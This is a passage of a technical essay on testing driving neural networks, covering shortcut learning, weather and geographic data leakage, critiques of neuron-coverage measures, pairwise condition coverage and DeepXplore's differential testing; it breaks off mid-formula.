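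The argument that a random split leaves learned rules untested is more convincing for combinations of features than for single features. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Many test pictures would activate its neuron for noses and many would activate its neuron for red, so a tester could reasonably say that the test covers both. Very few pictures would activate both neurons strongly, and only those could expose the fault. Since a network can combine features in far more ways than it has features, any test set will miss some combinations.

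Pei and colleagues also mention a real accident in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer that the system had failed to recognise as an obstacle. According to the explanation they cite, the system failed because the trailer was white, stood high off the ground and had a bright sky behind it. None of these features is unusual, but if each appeared independently in one in 20 pictures of trailers, all three would appear together in one in 8,000.

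A test set with one input that triggers the rule may still not reveal a mistake. The network might classify a particular clown correctly because his eyes and mouth outweigh his nose. If a rule applies to one in 10,000 inputs and causes a mistake on one in five of those, the tester needs about 150,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching a mistake.

Even when a random split includes a test input that exposes a learned rule, somebody has to notice the mistake. One wrong answer in 5,614 lowers the accuracy by 0.018 percentage points, about a hundredth of the margin of error. A developer who reads only the final score will miss it, but might catch it by looking through the individual mistakes and asking why the network mistook a clown for a car.

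### Wrong rules that give the right answers

More data from the same source will eventually include even very rare inputs, but it won't expose a wrong rule that agrees with the right one on all of that data. Du and colleagues' steering network, for example, seemed to be partly following the car in front. Suppose that in all the footage, the car in front stays on the same road as the camera car. "Follow the lane" and "follow the car in front" then give the same steering angle in every frame, so a network gets the same score with either rule, whichever frames end up in the test set. To tell the rules apart, the tester needs footage in which the car in front turns onto another road.

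Near agreement isn't unusual in real data, though perfect agreement probably is. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, consists of driving straight ahead. In such scenes the rule "carry on as before" usually works, and a car can follow it without a camera.

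To see how far this rule goes, they trained a small network called Ego-MLP without images. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command to go straight or turn. Its predicted path over the next three seconds was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. VAD and UniAD, two much larger networks that use cameras, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they also had the car's motion data, and by more than a metre without it.

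Li and colleagues fed blank images to VAD, one of the driving networks they tested. Its object detector stopped working entirely, but the average error of its planned path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so VAD had been making some use of the cameras. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the path error jumped to 3.19 metres. The networks had learned to rely mostly on the motion data, and the ordinary test could not reveal this because the images and speed always match in recorded drives. Li and colleagues could separate the effects of the two only by making inputs in which they didn't match.

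NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark created in response to this kind of result, leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. It gives a score out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly over four simulated seconds, instead of measuring distance from the human's path. A network that uses only motion data scores 66.4, while DrivoR, one of the leading networks that use cameras, scores 93.7.

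In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) asked whether a network must react to the traffic around it to score well on this benchmark. They replaced DrivoR's images of the current scene with stored encodings of images from up to ten earlier drives that had passed within 20 metres. These encodings could convey the road layout but not which cars were there now. This version of DrivoR still scored 91.1.

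Löwens and colleagues explain that the car's recorded motion often reveals whether the human driver has already started to brake. A network can combine this with the remembered road layout, drive cautiously for four seconds and avoid most collisions. The same approach works much less well in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark where the car starts from a standstill and has to complete longer routes. The version without current images scored 34.7 there, and the ordinary DrivoR scored 61.0. The ordinary DrivoR may well react to other cars, but a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence that it does.

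Researchers call rules of this kind shortcuts, and the resulting problem shortcut learning or causal confusion. Many driving networks perform worse in simulations where their actions affect what happens next than they do on recorded scenes, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes this drop to causal confusion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a network with a separate branch that plans from the scene without motion data, and reports that the network relies less on the shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

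### From Cityscapes to fog, snow and darkness

A wrong rule can also go undetected because the whole collection comes from one kind of weather. The Cityscapes team avoided heavy rain and snow, so a rule such as "the road is the smooth grey area at the bottom" could work in all their images. The ACDC images show how networks trained on Cityscapes perform in bad weather.

The usual score for labelling pixels is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). A tester computes the IoU of each class over the whole test set, averages the results over all classes (19 here), and usually reports the average as a percentage.

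Sakaridis and colleagues tested five networks that had trained only on Cityscapes. DeepLabv2, a standard design at the time, scored 38.0 on ACDC. HRNet, a newer and stronger one, scored 35.3, and only 20.6 on the night images. They also trained HRNet on ACDC's own training images and on both datasets together:

| HRNet trained on | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 80.4 | 35.3 |
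| ACDC only | not given | 75.0 |
| Both | 81.2 | 74.8 |

The first and last rows describe networks of the same design, HRNet, that do almost equally well on Cityscapes but differ by nearly 40 points in bad weather. HRNet can evidently learn rules that work in both settings, but the Cityscapes images did not favour those rules over others. A developer with only the Cityscapes scores could not have told the two networks apart.

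The ranking of the networks also changed with the training data. When both were trained only on Cityscapes, the older RefineNet scored 43.7 on ACDC, higher than HRNet. When both were trained on ACDC, HRNet scored 75.0 and RefineNet 65.3.

Newer networks perform much better under the change. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) presents a network that scores 83.7 in fog, 75.3 in snow and 57.9 at night, with Cityscapes as its only source of labelled street scenes. In the same comparison, the older type of network scored at most 24.3 at night. The new network is built around two foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge, general image collections. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, credits foundation models with much of the recent progress.

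Those general collections presumably include many fog and night pictures, so the improvement probably comes largely from more varied training data. It did not come from a better way of splitting Cityscapes. The new network is still about 26 points worse at night than in fog, a gap that no test on Cityscapes images could reveal.

### Test scenes on familiar streets

Random splits cause a different problem for video, because consecutive frames are almost identical. If a developer picks 20% of the frames at random for testing, the frames just before and just after a given test frame have a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of both being in the test set. The other 96% of test frames have at least one of these neighbours in the training set.

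This is a form of leakage, where the network gets information in training that it would not have in real use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a way to look for it by comparing compact fingerprints of the training and test images. Such overlap tends to be small in collections of everyday photographs. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found some in every dataset it analysed, but only about 1.5% of ImageNet's test images counted as leaked under the stricter of its two measures.

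Two of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* said that similar images from the same scene had ended up on both sides of a split. One warning sign was surprisingly good performance in situations for which the team had little data. The team also had recordings of the same place from opposite directions, which show the same things but don't look alike, so an image fingerprint would probably fail to match them. Members of the design and verification groups, however, had never come across a specific case of leakage in their work.

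Keeping each drive together prevents near-identical frames from landing in both the training and test data, but cars often return to the same streets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, studied this problem in online mapping, where a network uses a car's current sensor data to draw nearby lane dividers, road edges and crossings. Many such networks train on nuScenes, which covers only about five square kilometres. Its official split is by time and keeps each drive on one side, but 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples still lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

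Lilja and colleagues made a new split with separate areas for training and testing, which reduced these figures to about 1%. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, the best camera-based network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2, where just over 40% of the samples had overlapped, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

Some of that drop could be due to harder test scenes, since a new split changes the test set as well as the training set. But two other findings suggest that the networks remember streets from training. A network trained on the original split drew road edges that were completely hidden in the images, although it had no earlier frames to use. And when Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where remembering those streets helps, but by at most 0.7 on the new one, which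 tests the network on other streets.

Poh and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that plan a path. In NAVSIM, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a geographic split with an overlap of 0.2%, trained each network separately on the original and geographic splits, and scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The three networks with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the geographic split. The gap was 1.5 points for Ego-MLP, which has no camera and so can't recognise a place.

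The gap depended on whether an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction. For DiffusionDrive, the network whose score fell most, the gap was 6.9 points where one had and 0.7 points where none had. Training on a different drive through the same place helped almost as much as training on the test scene itself, which raised the score by about 7 points. The networks trained on the geographic split also scored zero more often, with DiffusionDrive doing so in 10.6% of scenes instead of 5.4%.

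The original versions could be said to have learned rules of the form "at this junction, the road bends left". The test exercises these rules, and they work there, but they are useless in another town. The rules for reading an unfamiliar junction get too little testing.

A few months earlier, however, Löwens and colleagues had considered memorised locations an unlikely explanation for DrivoR's performance. When they removed all the Pittsburgh scenes from its training data and tested it on Pittsburgh scenes only, its score went up slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. They used a later version of NAVSIM, which also tests networks on computer-generated views from positions away from the recorded path. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes, with DiffusionDrive and another network, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities.

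For recorded scenes, Poh and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they compared networks on identical scenes and found the loss mainly in places that the training drives had passed. DrivoR lost 3.4 points in their main experiment too, although they trained it only once on each split. They leave open whether remembered locations also help with generated views.

Overlap doesn't always raise scores. *BhopalMLS* (2026) introduces a lidar dataset for which networks classify each laser point. Of its test scenes, 306 overlap with training scenes and 180 do not. With 12 classes, the networks scored on average 0.33 points higher on the scenes without overlap, and their ranking on those scenes was much the same as on the full test set. The two groups contain different proportions of scenes from each route, so differences between routes could also affect the scores. Still, the result is plausible,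 because knowing the street probably helps much less with recognising a wall by its shape than with drawing a road that the sensors can't see.

### Splitting by city, drive or condition

Developers can prevent much of this leakage with a grouped split, which keeps everything from one drive, district or city in the same part. Cordts and colleagues did this for Cityscapes, assigning each city to training, validation or testing. They also stratified the split, giving each part equal shares of large, medium and small cities, of different regions, and of recordings from the beginning, middle and end of the year.

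To check the balance, Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the validation images and scored it on different portions of the test set. Its score varied by less than 1.5 points across regions and city sizes. It scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy autumn days. If they had tested only on autumn images, they would have overestimated the network's performance.

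Grouping frames by drive gives a better measure of how a network handles new situations, but the test contains fewer of them, so rare events are more likely to be missing. If an event lasts for ten frames of a single drive and a developer picks 20% of all frames at random for testing, there is an 89% chance that the test includes at least one of the ten, though neighbouring frames will probably be in the training set. If the developer picks 20% of the drives instead, the chance is 20%.

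Whole districts are also harder to balance than single scenes. In Poh and colleagues' geographic split, Las Vegas accounts for 55.6% of the test scenes, up from 33.5%. When they scored each network on the test set of its own split, LTF lost only 0.3 points, compared with 3.8 on identical scenes, and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. Changing the split had changed the difficulty of the test, which hid most of LTF's loss.

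Stratifying can ensure that a known rare category appears in the test set, but only if the developer gives it more than its natural share. If ten of Udacity's 107,010 frames showed a level crossing, a proportional test set would contain about 0.5 of them on average. The developer would have to deliberately put more in the test set, perhaps five, leaving five for training. The developer must also know which categories to stratify by, and nobody would choose red noses until a network had made a mistake on a picture of a clown. Stratifying also can't add conditions that the dataset lacks, such as heavy snow in Cityscapes.

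Choosing the test inputs by hand can bring in such cases, but the test error is then no longer a reliable estimate of the error in real use. Suppose 1% of real driving consists of hard scenes. Network A makes mistakes in 1% of ordinary scenes and 30% of hard ones, and network B in 2% and 10%. On a random sample, A has the lower expected error, 1.3% against 2.1%. On a hand-picked test with equal numbers of hard and ordinary scenes, B has the lower error, 6% against 15.5%. One might still prefer B if mistakes in hard scenes are the ones that injure people, but 6% is nearly three times its error rate on the road. Hand-picking also tends to find the faults that the tester already suspects, whereas a random sample doesn't depend on anyone's guesses.

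A tester can get some of both by sampling at random within each category, including extra examples of the rare ones, and then weighting the results:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of the category in real driving × accuracy in that category)

This estimate is unbiased if the shares are right, and it comes with a separate score for hard scenes. The tester still needs a random sample of real driving to estimate the shares, but sorting frames into categories takes far less work than outlining everything in them.

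## Can we measure how many learned rules a test set exercises?

Nobody can list the rules a network has learned, so testers have to measure something else to estimate how many a test set exercises. Pei and colleagues counted the neurons that the test set activates. Other researchers have since measured ranges of neuron output, combinations of neurons and the spread of activity across layers. These measures change with how varied the inputs are, but there is little evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

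### Code coverage

Testers of ordinary programs measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. For example, a cash machine's software might have ten lines that handle expired cards. If no test uses an expired card, those lines never run, and the tests can't reveal a fault in them. The coverage report shows the developer which lines did not run.

Measuring how much of the code a test set runs doesn't work for a neural network, because the same code runs for every input. The learned rules are in the weights, which the program treats as data. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen test inputs were enough to run all the Python code for each of their 15 networks, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

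The same ten inputs gave much lower neuron coverage, below 34% in every network and 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% in the three driving networks. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure than code coverage. I agree, but almost any quantity that changes with the input would also be a significantly better measure than code coverage.

### Counting neurons

The formula for neuron coverage is:

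NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) ÷ (number of neurons in the network)

Here T is the test set, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is the threshold. Pei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary eight-neuron network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. For a picture of a red car, the outputs of five neurons are above zero, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

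The formula printed in their paper has a "for all" sign where "at least one" belongs. Read literally, it counts only the neurons that every test input activates. Suppose a tester adds a picture of a face that activates four neurons, two of which the car also activated. With "at least one", coverage rises to 7/8, but with "for all" it falls to 2/8, and more tests could never raise it. They clearly meant "at least one input", which is the wording in the description of their experiments.

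Even the correct formula misses the fault in the paper's own example of the red-nosed clown. Ordinary pictures already cover the neurons for red and for noses separately, so adding a picture of the clown, which activates both at once, wouldn't raise the coverage.

### Choosing the threshold

In the experiment with ten inputs, the threshold was 0.75. Outputs in different layers can have very different sizes, so Pei and colleagues first rescaled them within each layer:

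scaled output = (output − lowest in the layer) ÷ (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

A neuron therefore counts as active if its output is high compared with its neighbours' outputs for the same input.

The choice of threshold largely determines the result. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of ordinary test images at four thresholds:

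| Threshold | DAVE2, a steering network | ResNet56, an image classifier | Average of eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.11% | 95.07% | 85.61% |
| 0.2 | 13.32% | 26.87% | 22.79% |
| 0.5 | 2.45% | 5.42% | 4.78% |
| 0.75 | 0.72% | 1.29% | 1.20% |

So the same images exercise most of the steering network or hardly any of it, depending on the threshold, and nothing in the network makes one threshold the right one.

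Researchers count a network's neurons in different ways. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 in each of two steering networks, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 in what appear to be the same two networks. These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces an output at every position. The counts probably differ because the first group counted each filter once and the second counted every position separately. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

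The highest coverage any test set could reach is also unknown. When Pei and colleagues measured how long it took to reach 100% coverage, they left out the fully connected layers of the image and driving networks because some neurons there are very hard to activate. Ordinary programs can also contain lines that no input will run, but a developer can read such a line and see why.

### The evidence from digits and PDF files

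Pei and colleagues argue that neurons tend to respond to different features, so inputs that trigger different rules should activate different neurons. To check this, they gave a network with 268 neurons 100 pairs of pictures showing the same handwritten digit and 100 pairs showing different digits. A single picture activated about 84 neurons. On average, pictures of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common, and pictures of different digits had 45.9.

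Two different digits therefore activated about 121 neurons together, and two examples of the same digit about 94. Neuron coverage thus depends on what is in the picture, but any network that can tell digits apart must react differently to them somewhere. Even different digits shared more than half their active neurons. The experiment did not examine whether coverage also distinguishes between rules for the same digit, such as one for a 7 with a crossbar and one for a 7 without.

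A test set can evidently reach full neuron coverage without exercising all the behaviour that matters. Pei and colleagues also trained three networks to detect malicious PDF files and tested them on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless ones, which together reached 100% neuron coverage. Yet when they altered 2,000 of the files to make the three networks disagree, they succeeded hundreds of times for each network.

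A network can be highly accurate even when its test set leaves many of its neurons uncovered. Three classifiers of handwritten digits were right more than 98% of the time, but the complete test set of 10,000 digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of their neurons.

### Finer measures

A finer version of the measure divides each neuron's output range into sections. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) describes several measures of this kind. The tester runs the training data through the network, records each neuron's lowest and highest output, and divides that range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all neurons' sections that the test inputs reach. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 5 in training and k is 10, each section is 0.5 wide, and test outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 2.2 cover two of the ten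 sections. Related measures count outputs outside the training range, a sign that the input is unlike anything in the training data.

These measures depend heavily on the size of the test set. Each input gives one output per neuron (counting each filter position as a separate neuron), so 100 inputs can reach at most 100 of a neuron's sections. With 1,000 sections per neuron (k = 1,000), those inputs can't cover more than 10% of them, however well the tester chose the inputs.

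Other measures look at combinations of neurons, as the clown example requires. The simplest records whether each neuron in a group is active, and counts how many of the possible patterns the tests produce. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs with four patterns each, or about two million patterns. Groups of three have 1.3 billion patterns in total. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of coverage in language models, left such measures out because they take too much computing.

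A version that needs less computation records only which neurons in each layer have the highest outputs and counts the distinct patterns. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried this with the top ten neurons and 10,000 test images, and found 10,000 patterns, one for each image. In this test, the measure therefore gave no more information than the number of images.

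Surprise coverage compares test inputs with the training data. For each training input, the tester records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons, often those in one of the last layers. A test input's surprise is a measure of how far its own outputs lie from these records, or of how unlikely they are in view of them. The tester divides the range of surprise values into intervals, up to some maximum, and counts how many of them the test set reaches. A good test set should contain familiar inputs as well as surprising ones. (Testers can also use surprise to decide which inputs are worth labelling.)

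Yuan and colleagues treat the layer as the basic unit, because neurons in the same layer tend to vary together. For each pair of neurons, they compute the covariance, which is far from zero when the two outputs rise and fall together or in opposite directions. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. Their measure, called Neural Coverage, averages the sizes of these covariances in each layer and adds up the layers:

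NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σ over all pairs (i, j) of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where m is the number of neurons in the layer. It needs no threshold, and a more varied test set should score higher.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps to find faults. They took two standard methods of producing adversarial images and added a second goal to each: spreading activity evenly across a layer, which tends to raise neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this goal and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including two steering networks trained on Udacity's data. They then correlated neuron coverage with the share of images the network got wrong.

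Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results. Only two showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 showed a negative one. Most of the correlations in either direction were weak. The second goal had a clearer effect: raising its weight from zero to 100,000 lowered the attacks' average success rate from 65% to 35%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that increasing neuron coverage is likely to harm defect detection. That seems right for tests generated by an attack that alters images partly to raise coverage. But adding any second goal to an attack will usually make it worse at its original one, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary test sets, where nobody has altered the images to raise coverage.

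Aghababaeyan and colleagues used unaltered images. They also argued that counting wrong answers is misleading, since many may come from the same flaw. They therefore grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To test this, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in a cluster. On average, the retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the cluster's remaining images correctly, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The errors in a cluster therefore seem to have a common cause, although the clusters are far from cleanly separated.

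They then drew 60 random samples of the same size from a test set and checked whether samples with higher coverage contained more faults. They repeated this for five sample sizes and six combinations of network and dataset, which made 30 settings. Neuron coverage had a statistically significant positive correlation with faults in two of the 30. Across all seven coverage measures, including versions of range and surprise coverage, 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one would expect about five by chance.

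Random samples from the same test set are much alike, which makes any correlation hard to detect. But under the same conditions, a measure called geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 settings. It doesn't use the network under test at all. A separate image network, VGG-16, describes each picture as a list of numbers, or a vector, and the measure is the squared volume that the vectors span:

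G = det(V × Vᵀ)

where each row of V describes one picture. Two nearly identical pictures have vectors that point in almost the same direction, so the volume is close to zero.

These correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.32 for one of the networks. VGG-16 also supplied the descriptions used to group the faults, which may have favoured a diversity measure based on the same descriptions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ruled out one version of this problem by showing that, in two of the networks, samples that covered more kinds of image in general did not contain more faults.

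### The argument over layer-wise coverage

Yuan and colleagues accept that the existing measures are poor, and argue that the mistake was to treat each neuron as a separate unit. To show this, they compared 10,000 real test images with 10,000 copies of 100 of them, each with a little random noise added, and with a larger set of 100,000 noisy copies. They reasoned that any sensible measure should give the real images the highest score.

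On one classifier, the real images raised neuron coverage by 2.15 percentage points over what the training data had reached. The 10,000 noisy copies raised it by 2.52 points and the 100,000 copies by 4.54, so neuron coverage apparently depended more on the number of images than on what they showed. Neural Coverage rose by 1.03 for the real images, 0.05 for the 10,000 copies and 0.47 for the 100,000 copies, the order Yuan and colleagues expected. Neural Coverage also rose more for adversarial images than for ordinary test images, whereas neuron coverage rose more for the ordinary ones.

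In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argued that Neural Coverage isn't really a coverage measure, because its value can fall when a tester adds inputs. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. If the tester adds two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5, it becomes

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5

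even though the larger test set includes everything in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and update the value only when it increases. But the result then depends on the order of the inputs. If +10 and −10 come first, the measure reaches 100 and stays there when +5 and −5 are added. If +5 and −5 come first, it starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so the total barely reflected most of the other layers. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

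Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues decided which test sets should score higher. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make a poor test. Kim and colleagues tried such images on 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The altered images exposed 46 mutants, and the ordinary test set exposed 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse.

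A test set made up entirely of strange cases can find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Coverage and fault-finding are different things, so a low correlation between them doesn't prove that a coverage measure is wrong. But it does mean that a developer can't take high coverage as a sign that few faults remain, which is mainly what people want to use it for.

### Language models, and novelty mistaken for error

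In an October 2026 study, Ren and colleagues tried seven coverage measures on language models. An adversarial input is new to the network, and the network also gets it wrong, so either property could explain a rise in coverage. Their design separates the two, which earlier experiments had often mixed up.

For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, both with small changes such as a misspelt word. The changes left the model's answer the same in one version and made it wrong in the other. They added each altered set to the original texts and compared the increases in coverage.

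Both sets raised coverage on most of the measures, and by almost the same amount. In models with the architecture of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the measure that counts outputs outside the training range rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the harmful ones. Averaged over 33 combinations of measure and model type, the harmful changes raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. Sixteen of the 33 differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it's far too small for a tester to learn much about errors from it. The original form of Neural Coverage fell when Ren and colleagues added texts that the models got wrong, which fits Kim and colleagues' objection.

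The measures did better at detecting variety. In 26 of the 33 combinations, coverage rose when the texts were more widely spread, and in 30 it rose when the classes were more evenly balanced. So a sharp difference in coverage between two test sets of the same size may well mean that one is more varied. But some measures have little room to rise. At a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 original texts already activated every neuron in BERT, one of the older language models in the study.

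### One neuron, several features

A more basic reason to doubt that counting neurons is a way to count rules is that neurons and features don't match one to one. Suppose a layer of a steering network has two neurons. A shadow activates only the first, a kerb activates only the second, and a lane marking activates both. Test images with shadows and kerbs but no lane markings would give 100% neuron coverage without exercising the lane-marking rule, which the car depends on most. Also, one image that triggers a rule involving forty neurons may raise coverage more than a dozen images combined would if each triggered a rule involving only one.

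Yuan and colleagues add that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the result. Unlike a line of code that doesn't run, an "inactive" neuron with a scaled output of 0.7 still passes a number on to the next layer.

The count can be arbitrary, because two networks that behave identically can have different neuron coverage on the same test set. In many networks, a neuron's output is its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights (and any constant added to the sum) by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, its output becomes ten times as large, but the next layer receives the same numbers. The network still gives the same answer to every input, so its rules presumably haven't changed. But the neuron will exceed any threshold above zero more often, and its neighbours' scaled outputs may shrink, so the coverage can change.

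One response is to count features instead of neurons. Researchers try to find features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's outputs as a combination of a few features from a long list. If the features are cleaner than the neurons, counting them would avoid part of the problem. Researchers would still have to show that test sets covering more features find more faults, which is where neuron coverage failed.

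### Rules drawn from successes and failures

A tester can also look for rules without examining the network's internals. For each test scene, the tester records whether a detector found the nearest car, along with properties that a person can understand, such as the weather and the car's distance and colour. A simple learning method, such as a decision tree, then searches for properties that separate the successes from the failures.

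Suppose a detector misses the car in 80 of 1,000 scenes, and 60 of these misses are among the 100 scenes with a dark car more than 40 metres away at dusk. The method would produce a rule such as "the detector usually misses dark, distant cars at dusk". The detector fails in 60% of the scenes that match the rule and in about 2% of the others. The tester can then count how many test scenes match each rule and collect more for the rules that have few.

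A developer can read and act on such a rule, which isn't possible with a neuron. But the rule describes when the network fails, not how it reaches its answer, so it may differ from the learned rule that causes the failures. If the dark cars all came from one badly lit street, the network may be reacting to the street. The method also needs a correct answer for every scene before it can begin, and it can't find a rule about a property that nobody recorded.

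### Covering combinations of road conditions

The remaining approach is to cover the situations a car may meet, without looking inside the network. Kim and colleagues describe an automated version, in which a generative model compresses each input into a short list of numbers and the tester counts the combinations of values that appear in the test set. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. For driving, people can also list the conditions by hand.

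Take five conditions with four possible values each:

- weather: clear, rain, fog or snow
- light: day, dusk, lit night or dark night
- road: motorway, town street, country road or roundabout
- lane markings: fresh, worn, missing or temporary
- nearest road user: car, lorry, cyclist or pedestrian

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Outlining one scene for each would take 1,536 hours at the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image.

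Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of values, on the assumption that most faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them. The five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair of conditions has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 in all. A single scene covers ten of them, one for each pair of conditions. So at least 16 scenes are necessary, and 16 are enough if no two scenes repeat a pair:

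| | Day | Dusk | Lit night | Dark night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | motorway, fresh, car | town street, missing, pedestrian | country road, temporary, lorry | roundabout, worn, cyclist |
| **Rain** | town street, worn, lorry | motorway, temporary, cyclist | roundabout, missing, car | country road, fresh, pedestrian |
| **Fog** | country road, missing, cyclist | roundabout, fresh, lorry | motorway, worn, pedestrian | town street, temporary, car |
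| **Snow** | roundabout, temporary, pedestrian | country road, worn, car | town street, fresh, cyclist | motorway, missing, lorry |

Each pair of values from different conditions appears in exactly one of the 16 scenes. For example, the only scene with both fog and a pedestrian is on the motorway at night. Labelling all 16 scenes would take 24 hours at the same rate. Sixteen scenes drawn at random, with every value equally likely, would cover about 103 of the 160 pairs on average. Sixteen scenes from real driving would cover even fewer, because most driving takes place in ordinary weather on ordinary roads.

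The Tesla accident with the white trailer involved three features at once, but sixteen scenes cover only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 scenes, and 64 are enough for these five conditions.

One scene per combination is also a weak test, since a network that misses one in five pedestrians in fog will pass a single such scene 80% of the time. Full coverage is measured only against the list that people wrote, which here has no level crossings.

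Even so, this kind of coverage has a clear advantage over counting neurons, because the tester can see from a gap what kind of input to look for. That input may be hard to find. Few collections of recorded driving will contain a cyclist on a motorway at dusk, in the rain, with temporary lane markings. The tester would have to stage or generate such a scene, and would then need the right answer for it.

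## Can disagreement between networks stand in for labels?

A tester can make a picture of a cyclist on a rainy motorway, run several networks on it and check whether their answers agree. If they don't, at least one network is probably wrong, and nobody has had to label the picture. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore on this idea, and it found thousands of disagreements. But the method doesn't show which network is wrong, and it misses mistakes that all the networks share. Experiments from the last two years suggest that such mistakes are common.

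### Comparing programs that should agree

Differential testing means giving the same input to several systems built for the same task and treating disagreement as a sign of error. Software testers have long used it on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Two compilers may translate a program differently, but both translations should print the same result. If one prints 12 and the other 13, at least one compiler has a fault, and a tester can look up the correct result in the language's definition.

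The method also works well on the software that carries out a network's arithmetic. *Scalpel* (2025) runs the same driving network on the same input in two software frameworks, one for the cloud and one for the car, and reports a bug if the outputs differ by more than a set threshold. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) does much the same with several libraries, and also reports a bug if one library crashes on an input that another handles.

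In all these cases, the systems are supposed to compute the same thing, whereas two separately trained steering networks are only supposed to drive well. Each network has learned its own rules, and there is no specification where a tester could look up the right steering angle.

### How DeepXplore searches for a disagreement

Accurate networks agree on most ordinary images, so a tester who simply waited for disagreements would find few. DeepXplore changes images until a disagreement appears:

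1. It runs all the networks on an unlabelled seed input and notes the answer they share, c.
2. It picks one network at random, j, to push away from that answer.
3. It picks a neuron that no test input has activated yet, n.
4. It computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective below.
5. It adjusts these changes to satisfy the constraints, and applies them to the image.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until network j's answer differs from the others'. It then saves the image and moves on to the next seed.

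The objective is:

objective(x) = Σ over all k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

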